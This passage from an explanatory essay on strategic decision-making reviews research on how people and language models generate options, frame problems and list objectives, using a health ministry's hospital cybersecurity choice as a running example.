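| Median estimate of reasonable actions still missing | 4 | 5 |

The graduate students did much better even without relevant expertise, which Engelmann and Gettys attribute to divergent thinking, the skill used in tasks such as thinking of uses for a coat hanger. That would also explain why the mechanics and curriculum advisers in the laboratory's earlier studies did little better than amateurs, since mechanics, for example, aren't hired for this skill.

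The evidence for divergent thinking is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Scores on the test correlated at 0.43 and 0.49 with two measures of performance, but the researchers calculated these across both groups together, so anything else that made graduate students better at the task would have raised the correlations too. The graduate students had also practised on the department problem, where the researchers pushed them to continue after they wanted to stop. They earned $5 an hour, while the undergraduates received course credit. Age does not seem to be the reason, since it had almost no correlation with performance among 60 participants in an earlier experiment. Engelmann and Gettys regard the effect of expertise as unsettled and recommend comparing experts and non-experts who are equally good at divergent thinking.

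### How much a pooled list can establish

Nobody tried out the actions in these experiments, so "good" means only that raters thought an action was good. Ratings from students and from people with expert knowledge of parking led to nearly the same conclusions, and so did trees that the researchers built in different ways. But all the raters could have been wrong about the same things. Raters will also have overrated some actions, and a long list gives more chances for that to happen, so a few of the 25 good actions were probably not so good.

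Predictably, a crowd thinks of more options than any one of its members. The experiments measured the gap and found that people were unaware of it. The standard was at least within human reach, because the best graduate students came close to the highest possible performance score.

The 10% figure is a poor estimate of what a professional adviser would achieve. The students worked from memory, mostly in one sitting, and could not ask other universities how they had dealt with parking. An adviser with a month and a research budget should do better, though the same search habits probably affect where the adviser looks.

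Almost all of the evidence on how people generate possible actions comes from one laboratory and a few problems. Gettys reported the work to the Navy, and he, Pliske and colleagues later published it in a psychology journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987). In the Navy report, Gettys cites a 1980 study by Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth with similar results, but invites researchers who doubt his conclusions to test them on other tasks. He acknowledges that he and his colleagues may share some of the biases they found in their participants.

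### How many options organisations consider

The best-known evidence from real decisions comes from the management researcher Paul Nutt, who used mainly interviews to reconstruct how organisations had made decisions. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) examines 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada. Half of the decisions failed. Nutt traces the failures to managers who imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives and used their power to push the plan through. Managers did better when they explained why action was needed, set objectives, searched widely and involved the key people. In two out of three decisions, managers used failure-prone tactics.

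The business school IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* reports that decision-makers in Nutt's studies considered just one alternative in seven out of ten cases. More than half of those decisions failed, compared with less than a third of decisions with two or more alternatives. If half of all the decisions failed, these figures imply a failure rate of at least 57% with one alternative. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large across a few hundred decisions.

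The gap does not show that a second option prevents failure, because differences in how well organisations are run could also produce it. Suppose decisions failed 25% of the time in well-run organisations and 65% of the time in badly run ones, however many options were considered. If badly run organisations made 80% of the single-option decisions and 20% of the others, the failure rates would be 57% and 33%, much the same as Nutt's. Such a pattern is quite plausible, because a manager who imposes a favourite solution will tend to skip setting objectives and consulting people as well as searching for alternatives. The gap could also understate the benefit of searching, because people may search longest when a problem is hard, and decisions about hard problems fail more often anyway.

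It is also hard to tell which decisions failed. Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, point out that strategic decisions have no clear end point at which to judge them. Nutt's book *Why Decisions Fail* suggests that the true failure rate may be above half, since organisations cover up failures that escape public attention. Interviewees who know that a decision went badly may also remember the search as more careless than it was.

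Nutt's figures also leave out the options that nobody considered. A company that compared two plans counts as having searched more widely than one that looked at a single plan, even if both missed the same much better plan. Nutt had real outcomes, which the parking experiments lacked, but no list of missed options like theirs. Managers with only one option should still take that as a warning, because the effort of asking a few people separately for another is small compared with the harm from most strategic mistakes.

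## What AI systems add to the menu of options

Asking several people separately for options takes days. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can list a hundred options in minutes, and running it again costs almost nothing. The health ministry would certainly get a longer list, but it may not include the central team, which is the option that matters here. In the Oklahoma experiments, extra time and a partner's ideas also made lists longer, mostly by adding variations.

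### From a prompt to a shortlist

A language model writes by calculating which words are likely to come next and picking among them partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. People who want good ideas from a model usually generate far too many, delete the duplicates and rank the rest. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, describe one such pipeline in detail. They wanted research ideas about prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct language models, on seven topics such as coding and factual accuracy. For each topic, their program did the following:

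- It searched for related papers and put ten of them into each prompt, along with examples of good ideas.
- It generated 4,000 short ideas. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.
- It deleted any idea whose text was too similar to that of an earlier one.
- It ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament. A model compared two proposals at a time and gave a point to the better one.

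Each of the last three steps can lose the option of a central team. Suppose a model proposes it once in every 2,000 ideas. A list of 100 ideas then has a 5% chance of including it, and a list of 4,000 has an 86% chance, so generating many ideas works well. If the model proposes it once in every 200,000 ideas, a list of 4,000 has only a 2% chance. Si and his colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and that later batches contained fewer and fewer new ones. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024.

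Varying the prompt can make rare ideas more likely. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to vary the prompt on one task, inventing a product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. To measure variety, they used software that represents the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers and calculates how similar any two ideas are. The variety score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas, so a higher score means the ideas are more varied.

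| Source of the ideas | Variety |
| --- | --- |
| MBA students, 2021 | 0.773 |
| Mixture of ideas from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, with random Shakespeare sonnets in the prompt | 0.686 |
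| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (2023), plain prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

The bottom row is the most useful warning, because starting a new session for every idea is more like asking one person for their first thought a hundred times than asking a hundred independent people. A model that writes a long list in one session at least has its earlier ideas available. Asking for bolder ideas also backfired, because many of the products just had added scents. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, helped a little, but setting it too high produced nonsense.

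Personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, did well here but may not elsewhere. Terwiesch and his colleagues also reanalysed data from *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024), which collected business ideas for reusing materials. In all four comparisons, the AI's ideas were more alike when the prompt included a random persona than when it had none.

Deleting duplicates can remove distinct options, because the software compares what texts are about rather than how each option would work. "Give hospitals grants to hire technicians who install fixes" and "Hire a central team of technicians to install fixes in hospitals" share most of their words. If the similarity cut-off is too loose, the program will delete whichever came second. Si and his colleagues chose their cut-off by looking at examples, and a different choice would have left more or fewer than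 200 ideas.

Ranking ideas is the weakest step. The study's ranker could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71% of the time, but it could tell the study's better-reviewed ideas from its worse-reviewed ones only 53% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. This is partly because the reviews were an unreliable standard, as the human reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time. Still, when one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand, only 17 of his 49 choices matched the ranker's, and reviewers gave his selection a higher average overall score (5.34 out of 10, against 4.85 for the ranker's).

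A ranker may also consistently favor certain kinds of options, which is worse than being noisy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave leading models seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly chose standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term, even when the researchers varied the company's circumstances. Levina reports that this held almost uniformly across thousands of simulations. The test asked models to choose between named strategies, so it is weak evidence about which strategies they can come up with. But if a model with these biases ranks the ministry's list, an unfashionable option may never reach the minister, even if the model generated it many times.

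### Average quality

Judges usually rate AI ideas higher than human ones on average. Terwiesch and his colleagues compared 200 product ideas from a class of 50 MBA students with 200 from GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. About 20 college-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's, and 49% for GPT-4's when the prompt included six successful past ideas.

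Models write fluently, so the raters might have been responding to the writing rather than the ideas. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and showed them to new raters. The rewriting raised purchase intent by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the ideas, though MBA students probably write better pitches than most people.

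Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, ran a test closer to strategy, using ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European accelerator, a programme that funds and mentors new companies. GPT-3.5 read each entrepreneur's statement of the problem and wrote the rest of a new plan. 250 people with investment experience each assessed ten plans, seeing either the human or the AI version of each. They rated the AI versions 0.14 standard deviations higher and recommended accepting them five percentage points more often, from a base of 57%.

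The AI versions were rated higher only when the original plan came from a weak entrepreneur. They scored 0.29 standard deviations better than the five plans that the accelerator had rejected, and no differently from the five it had accepted. However, ten plans is a small sample, and the model did not have to find a problem worth solving.

Boussioux and colleagues' challenge attracted 125 people from various industries. The researchers also produced solutions by prompting GPT-4. Then 300 outside evaluators each judged 13 of the 234 solutions. The AI-assisted solutions scored higher on viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality, but the crowd's were more novel. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of the evidence, gives average novelty scores of 3.51 for the crowd, 3.23 for AI without interactive guidance and 3.47 for AI with it. So a person who keeps asking the model for something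 different can recover most of the lost novelty.

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. Newer models would probably produce better options on average, and the typical AI option is unlikely to be worse now than the typical amateur's.

### The best few ideas

The ministry will choose only one or two options, so high average quality helps it little unless the best ideas are also good. The best idea on a list improves when the list is longer, the average quality is higher, or the ideas vary more in quality. Models clearly help with the first two.

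Of the 40 highest-rated product ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' experiment, 35 came from GPT-4 and five from students, so an AI idea was seven times as likely as a student's to be in the top tenth. But the students matched GPT-4 on ideas that were both good and new, with exactly the same number above the median for purchase intent and novelty. GPT-4's lead came from products that people wanted but found fairly familiar.

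The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product, so the kinds of ideas GPT-4 missed in this experiment were mostly poor. This is good evidence against assuming that the ideas an AI misses must include brilliant ones. But consumers who judge a product quickly may undervalue strange ideas, and a single strange idea can be worth a great deal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes one from the human crowd in Boussioux and colleagues' contest, for bricks made of foundry dust and waste plastic that lock together like Lego. Most of the unusual ideas in that contest came from people working without AI.

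### Variety across the list

Variety matters most when the ministry can adopt several measures or does not yet know what will work. People have usually produced more varied ideas than AI systems. The average similarity between two product ideas was 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for students, and at least 80% of that gap remained after a model rewrote all the ideas in one style. Terwiesch and his colleagues also found that people's ideas were more varied in data from three other studies, although the difference was tiny in one of them.

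Using AI may also make people's ideas more alike. *AI and jobs* describes an experiment with 776 participants at Procter & Gamble, who worked alone or in teams, with or without AI. Using AI made the ideas of different groups of participants converge. This may help an individual, since AI can supply the kind of idea that a colleague from another department would have had, but it reduces the company's benefit from asking people in both departments.

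Newer models propose more varied ideas, but not reliably. By early 2025, the best single models were close to the students in variety, but o3-mini, released that January, did worse than the original GPT-4 because it kept proposing desk organisers. Mixing models from four companies is a cheap and sensible precaution, since it made the ideas statistically indistinguishable in variety from the students'.

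A high variety score doesn't guarantee good coverage, because a hundred varied ideas can still all miss the same area. Terwiesch and his colleagues also measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest idea on GPT-4o's list. As the list grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell from 0.762 to 0.711. They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous, since making the list ten times as long brought the nearest match only 12% closer on average and 7% closer in the hardest case.

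The largest test of newer models concerns scientific research. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) extracted the central idea from each of 11,683 published papers, mostly with AI help, and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by motive and method. Its labels had agreed well with the researchers' labels on a test set.

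| | Published human ideas | AI ideas, range across nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Human researchers more often set out to explain something, measure it, find out how it fails or build a tool. Even for the model closest to the human pattern of motives, about 35% of the ideas would have had to change category to match it. In all three pairs of models from the same family, the larger model's ideas had a slightly narrower range of motives. The models' individual ideas were often respectable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were slightly better than the human ones at identifying a precise bottleneck.

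Part of this difference may come from the study's set-up. The prompt gave each model a handful of papers and told it to look for gaps across them, which encourages answers that connect the papers. The human authors had read much more than a few abstracts, had probably discarded ideas along the way, and had got their papers published. A fairer test would compare the models with researchers given the same abstracts and ten minutes. But a ministry that gives a model a folder of background papers and asks for options is doing much the same as Chen and colleagues did, and can expect many proposals to combine what is in the folder.

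### Results once someone carries out the idea

All of these ratings are guesses about what would happen. In the original 2024 study by Si and his colleagues, experts rated the AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10). *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how good such guesses are by having 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24, but the researchers didn't know which kind they had. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

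| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored much higher than the other group's ideas at first and slightly lower at the end. The final difference was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once, so the study does not show that the AI ideas were worse. Their scores did, however, fall more on all four measures.

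One reason is that some AI proposals promised things nobody could deliver in three months. Six called for panels of human judges, such as native speakers of several languages. The panels impressed the first reviewers, but the people doing the work replaced them with automatic scoring. Excluding those six proposals did not change the conclusion. The more general reason is that the first reviewers had to assume the method would work, while later reviewers could see that it often didn't.

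This should lower confidence in the earlier comparisons too. For most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out correlated only weakly with its score afterwards, and nobody carried out the business plans or product ideas. AI options may well be better on average, but ratings of untested ideas probably exaggerate the difference.

The AI ideas in that study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used newer models. A model proposed ways to train small AI systems better, software ran the experiments, and the model saw the results before proposing more. Some new proposals combined the strengths of earlier successful ones, and others had to differ from everything tried so far.

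| | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a small model on maths problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results came from a Stanford class for the maths task and a public leaderboard for the second task. The AI's winning method for maths removed two components of the standard algorithm and then carefully adjusted the settings. With results to guide it, a model can therefore improve a lot using familiar methods, although people who had competed on the second task were still far ahead.

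Si and colleagues also trained a model on the results to make it more likely to propose ideas that had scored well. This improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Any company that trains an AI adviser on ratings of its suggestions runs the same risk. Safe, decent proposals nearly always get good ratings and most long shots get bad ones, so training for the average rating teaches the model to stop proposing long shots.

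### Why mathematics is different

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical constructions that people had failed to find for decades. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Fable by July 2026. The conjecture said that if a certain quantity calculated from the derivatives of a map built from polynomials is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the map. The counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the quantity and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which makes reversal impossible. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

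A low success rate hardly matters when checking takes so little effort. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company published solutions or progress on 372 problems that October, or roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Nobody had to predict which attempts would succeed, and the unusual ones had the same chance as the rest.

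The ministry can't treat options like this. If a model gives it 4,000 ways to protect hospitals, the ministry can try perhaps two. The results would be noisy and take years to arrive, and the ministry would never learn how the other 3,998 would have worked. So someone has to choose which options to try before seeing any results, using the kind of judgement that did so badly in the study of research ideas. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, adds that competitors react to a strategy, that the goal is often hard to state precisely, and that someone must be accountable if it fails. It predicts that organisations will hand decisions to AI first where they can measure performance, as in routine pricing, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

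Research on training small AI systems falls somewhere in between, because an experiment takes minutes or hours. Parts of a strategic option can also be tested fairly quickly. The ministry could find out in a week whether the law lets a central team work on hospital computers, which would be enough to rule out some options.

### Wider menus or more of the same?

*Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) includes two opposing readings of this evidence. Felipe Csaszar argues that AI widens the search for options, because managers have to ration their effort while a computer can combine millions of business models and markets and pick out promising ones, as chess programs do with moves. Teppo Felin argues that AI recombines the past. He imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633, and argues that its output would contradict Galileo's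 claim that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Felin is right that a model tends to repeat the consensus when asked what is true. But his stronger claim, that a model cannot go beyond its training data, is hard to reconcile with the Jacobian counterexample, which was not in any existing text. Csaszar's comparison with chess is weak because a chess program can work from a rough sense of which moves are good only by playing millions of games to the end and seeing the results, and strategy is harder to check. He accepts this, and says that AI will learn strategy only if people make strategy easier to verify.

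Other research in the same special issue suggests why both readings seem plausible. According to its introduction, Sen and colleagues asked people and eight models to find business analogies that fitted a problem, a common way of finding options that have worked elsewhere. People overlooked many good analogies but rarely proposed bad ones, while the models missed few good ones but added many that only sounded right. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) similarly summarises recent tests as showing that leading models write coherent business strategies but struggle to respond to competitors or find a distinctive position.

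The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because a widely known option can still be new to the person deciding. Better public transport, the best-rated answer to the Oklahoma parking problem, is a very ordinary idea, yet few students thought of it. A model that only listed standard answers would probably have included it, and would have improved most students' lists. Since people typically miss most of the good options that others can name, AI almost certainly already gives people options they would not have thought of.

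It is much less clear whether an AI system often supplies options that nobody would have named, and the research on variety gives some reason to doubt it. A health ministry loses nothing if other countries get the same list from the same model, but a company does if its competitors get the same list, because a strategy is worth less when everyone adopts it.

The ministry should use AI to suggest options, but only after its staff have written their own lists, since seeing specific examples tends to pull people towards similar ideas. It should then ask models from several companies, giving each a variety of starting points, and remove only the obvious duplicates. Someone who knows hospitals should read all the remaining options rather than only a model's top ten, since two hundred one-line options take less than an hour to read.

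## Choosing the frame: which problem, whose goals, what counts as success

More options won't help the health ministry much if they all address the wrong problem. The ministry described its problem as slow installation of fixes, so the options it is considering, which are grants, a deadline and a central team, are all ways to install fixes faster. It could instead have asked, as Adviser Y did, whether hospitals can keep treating patients during an attack, when they may lose access to records and test results.

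A frame is the choice of which problem to solve, for whom, over what period and by what measure of success. Two possible frames for the ministry are:

| Part of the frame | Speed of repair | Continuity of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Hospitals are slow to install fixes | Hospitals stop treating patients when their systems are down |
| Objectives | Close known flaws quickly and cheaply | Keep patients safe and treatment running at a reasonable cost |
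| Boundary | Hospital IT departments | Also wards, laboratories, ambulances and neighbouring hospitals |
| Period | The 30 days after a fix appears | The first three days of an attack |
| Measure of success | Fewer than 10% of hospitals still have known critical flaws | Attacked hospitals carry out at least 90% of urgent treatment |
| Options that come to mind | Grants, a deadline, a central team | Backup systems, practice with paper records, agreements to take each other's patients |

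Practising with paper records would not fix any flaws, so under the first frame it looks like a waste of money. The central team looks best under the first frame, but under the second it helps only by preventing some attacks, since attackers can also get in with a stolen password. The second frame also changes the outcome to forecast, so the ministry can't reuse its figures of 40%, 35% and 20%, which are all chances of meeting the 10% target.

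Changing one or two parts of the frame can also matter. If the ministry kept the first problem but looked ten years ahead, it might require software makers to sell hospitals products that update themselves. That option also needs a wider boundary, because the ministry would be regulating the makers rather than the hospitals.

Decision researchers distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. For most ministers, installing fixes quickly is a means to the fundamental objective of keeping patients safe. Means objectives are often easier to measure, but people can meet them without achieving the fundamental objective. For example, hospitals could hit the ministry's target by leaving their oldest machines off the list for scanning. *Can AI Do Strategy?* counts this kind of gaming among the obstacles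 to handing strategic decisions to AI.

### Why two frames have no common score

Suppose each frame has its own adviser. The first correctly forecasts a 40% chance of meeting the repair target with grants. The second correctly forecasts an 80% chance of meeting the treatment target with backup systems. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.16, and the second is better only because its event is easier to predict. If both advisers answered both questions, the ministry could compare them fairly as forecasters, but it still wouldn't know which question to act on.

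Facts can settle part of the choice. Suppose the ministry has these estimates for a typical hospital:

| | Chance of a successful attack in a year | Days of care lost per attack | Expected days lost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Grants | 6% | 10 | 0.6 |
| Backup systems | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |

Forecasters could supply these figures, and events would eventually show how accurate they were. If the ministry's only goal is to reduce lost care, it should buy backup systems, and pursuing the repair target would have led it to choose the wrong option.

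But suppose every successful attack also exposes patients' records, which backup systems do nothing to prevent. With grants, the hospital loses 0.2 more days of care a year than with backup systems, but a theft of records is four percentage points less likely. Whether grants are better therefore depends on whether the ministry thinks one theft is worse than losing five days of care (0.2 ÷ 0.04). That is a value judgement, and no event can show it to be right or wrong. Patients, hospital managers and taxpayers may disagree about it, so the ministry also has to decide whose judgement counts.

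### How many of their own objectives people miss

Judgements of value might seem to be the one part of a decision where people need no adviser, since a minister knows better than anyone what the minister wants. But people are surprisingly bad at listing what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three studies with business students, each about a decision that mattered to the participants. Two groups imagined choosing their MBA programme again, and a third was in the middle of choosing a summer internship. The procedure had four steps:

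- Participants listed every objective that was relevant to them.
- They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked those that were relevant.
- They matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had missed.
- They ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

| | MBA, full-time students | MBA, executives | Internship |
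| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the participant's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share missed | 56% | 54% | 53% |

The paper's abstract says that participants omitted nearly half of their objectives, but the averages come to slightly more than half.

Many of the missed objectives were important. The executives ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves. By that ranking, 35% had failed to list their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students gave an average rating of 7.4 out of 9 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to the ones they had missed. For comparison, they gave 4.7 to an objective that few of them had ticked and 2.9 to one the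 researchers had made up.

People tended to remember the objectives that mattered most to them. In the first study, they missed 56% of the objectives they ticked but only 28% of their top five. That makes the result a little less alarming, though someone who forgets one of their five main reasons for choosing a school could easily choose the wrong one.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the omissions. The internship students had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, but did no better than the others. In the first study, people who wrote short lists did not later recognise more missed objectives than people who wrote long ones.

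A stronger objection is that ticking a box is easy and the master lists divided objectives finely. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing a résumé, improving one's chances of a full-time offer and working at a well-known company, so a student who forgot all three had arguably forgotten one objective. On the other hand, participants were generous in matching their own objectives to the list. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making networking contacts. The true share could be somewhat above or below half, but it is clearly large.

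The same thing happened in a real company. In 1995, Keeney began helping Seagate Software define its objectives. The disc-drive maker Seagate was assembling the company from about a dozen acquired firms. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about groups they might have neglected, such as customers and shareholders, and let them amend their lists of objectives afterwards. The combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had named 14. Only six of the 12 had mentioned increasing shareholder value, and only one had mentioned any objective concerning society. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it described the company's objectives.

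Some executives may have thought shareholder value too obvious to mention, and it is easier to agree with a list in a meeting than to endorse each item alone. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence that overlooking objectives leads to worse decisions. It probably does sometimes, because a person who forgets an objective can't use it to compare options or think of new ones.

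### Prompts that widen the frame

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*) studied why people miss objectives. They first asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them what they had left out and asked them why. About 49% of the usable answers described thinking too narrowly, such as getting stuck on a few aspects of the choice, and another 36% described not thinking hard enough. People are not always right about why they forgot something, but these two explanations suggest different remedies.

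The researchers ran three experiments to test several ways of helping people list more objectives. Two methods worked without lowering the quality of the objectives. One gave people the names of categories to fill in, and the other challenged them to add more while warning them that important objectives were missing. Showing people sample objectives, or challenging them without the warning, helped less.

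This fits the Oklahoma parking experiments, in which general strategies led students to more new ideas than specific examples did. A category name, like a general strategy, directs people to a new area and leaves them to search it. The warning probably works because people otherwise think they have finished. A ministry official could therefore ask the minister separately about patients, staff and taxpayers, and about the days of an attack and the months after it. The official should then say that the list is almost certainly incomplete and ask for five more objectives.

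The Oklahoma researchers also tried to improve how people defined the problem. Nearly all their students had thought of building more parking spaces, but only 37% had thought of making better use of the existing ones. Gettys suspected that the students had defined the problem too narrowly. In a separate study, people judged how similar the proposed solutions were, and their answers suggested that they saw the problem in terms of car parks and buses rather than as an example of a shortage.

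So the researchers taught some students strategies for analysing shortages and had them practise on the problem of starvation in India. These students then applied the strategies to the parking ideas they had listed in an earlier session. A second group spent the same time memorising their earlier ideas, and a third resumed the task.

| | Broad approaches in the first session, out of six | New approaches in the second |
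| --- | --- | --- |
| Training in problem analysis | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Memorising earlier ideas | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| No preparation | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The trained students added significantly more approaches than those with no preparation, but not significantly more than those who had memorised their ideas. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from students rereading their own lists. The training changed the kinds of ideas students had. Those with no preparation mostly added more forms of transport and more places to build car parks. The trained students more often suggested using existing spaces better, reducing the number of people who needed to park, or tackling the problem indirectly.

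### The first explanation tends to stick

Pliske and Gettys gave participants a case history of a young man who takes over a small-town Ford dealership after his father's death. They asked each participant to write a convincing story in which the business succeeded or failed because of either the man's personality or the economy. Participants then wrote at least five alternative stories.

The alternatives still tended to rely on the cause in the first story. People who had started with the man's personality kept returning to it and neglected the economy. They remembered the rest of the case history well, but they had already interpreted it to fit the first story. They wrote roughly as many successes and failures as anyone else, so they had not become more optimistic or pessimistic. If a ministry's officials are told in their first briefing that slow IT departments are to blame for attacks,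 they may likewise find it hard to see the problem any other way, even when they consider several scenarios.

Taking someone else's perspective had little effect in the one Oklahoma test of it, though it is often suggested as a way to escape a frame. Participants imagined that guerrillas had seized the French embassy in a South American country. Each took the part of a guerrilla, a hostage or an adviser to the French president, and listed the five actions France was most likely to take. The lists were broadly similar, though every "guerrilla" predicted at least one military action while some of the others predicted none, and "hostages" leaned towards actions that would benefit both sides. In a second experiment, telling the "guerrillas" what the French government wanted made only a subtle difference.

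Gettys warns that a laboratory exercise may not capture the pressures of a real crisis. The test was also narrow, because everyone answered the same question about what France would do. Participants told to free the hostages would have been solving a different problem from those told to keep the guerrillas' cause alive, and their lists might have differed much more.

### How a chatbot changes a person's view of a problem

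A language model can list considerations from many fields in seconds, so it might help people see more of a problem. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 348 people who had held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. Participants watched crowdfunding videos for two start-ups, one selling a water-filter bottle and the other a charging and storage product for power sockets. They listed each company's pros and cons and predicted which would do better. The bottle had succeeded and the other product had failed. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and some had only three minutes per start-up.

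The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as market size, costs and value to the customer. Breadth was the number of categories a person covered, and depth was the average number of points in each. Chatbot use went with greater breadth (a correlation of 0.45) and less depth (−0.44). The share of people who picked the right start-up did not differ significantly between the groups:

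| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% |

A printed list of the ten categories might have increased breadth as much as the chatbot did, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons according to the same kind of criteria that they used to measure breadth. The loss of depth is partly arithmetic, because anyone who spreads the same number of points over more categories has fewer in each. People who used the chatbot also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis.

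The foresight result is weak evidence either way. Across both time conditions, 65% of chatbot users and 58% of the others were right. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of 18. Everyone judged the same two companies, so the result might differ for another pair. It also concerns people who use a chatbot, so we can learn little from it about how well AI forecasts alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes this distinction when discussing the study.

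Even a perfect version of this experiment would miss much of the value of a better frame. Kanis and colleagues chose the question, which start-up would succeed, so a broader view could help only by improving the answer. A real investor with a broader view might decide that neither company was worth the money, or that the choice depended on how soon the fund needed to be repaid.

A randomised trial at the business school INSEAD came closer to testing AI's effect on framing. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that 305 MBA students produced more options when they had help from a language model. Their options became less strategically focused if the help began while they were still defining the problem, but not if the model helped only with producing and evaluating options. The proposed explanation is that the model's early suggestions anchored everything that followed, much as the first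 story did in the dealership experiment. The researchers proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs its own test, and less focused options are not necessarily worse. Still, writing down the problem before consulting a model would take the ministry little effort.

### Resisting a bad frame and proposing a better one

People often put assumptions into the questions they ask. An official might write, "Given that hospitals are slow to install fixes, should we use grants or a deadline?" An AI adviser can help by not being misled by such wording.

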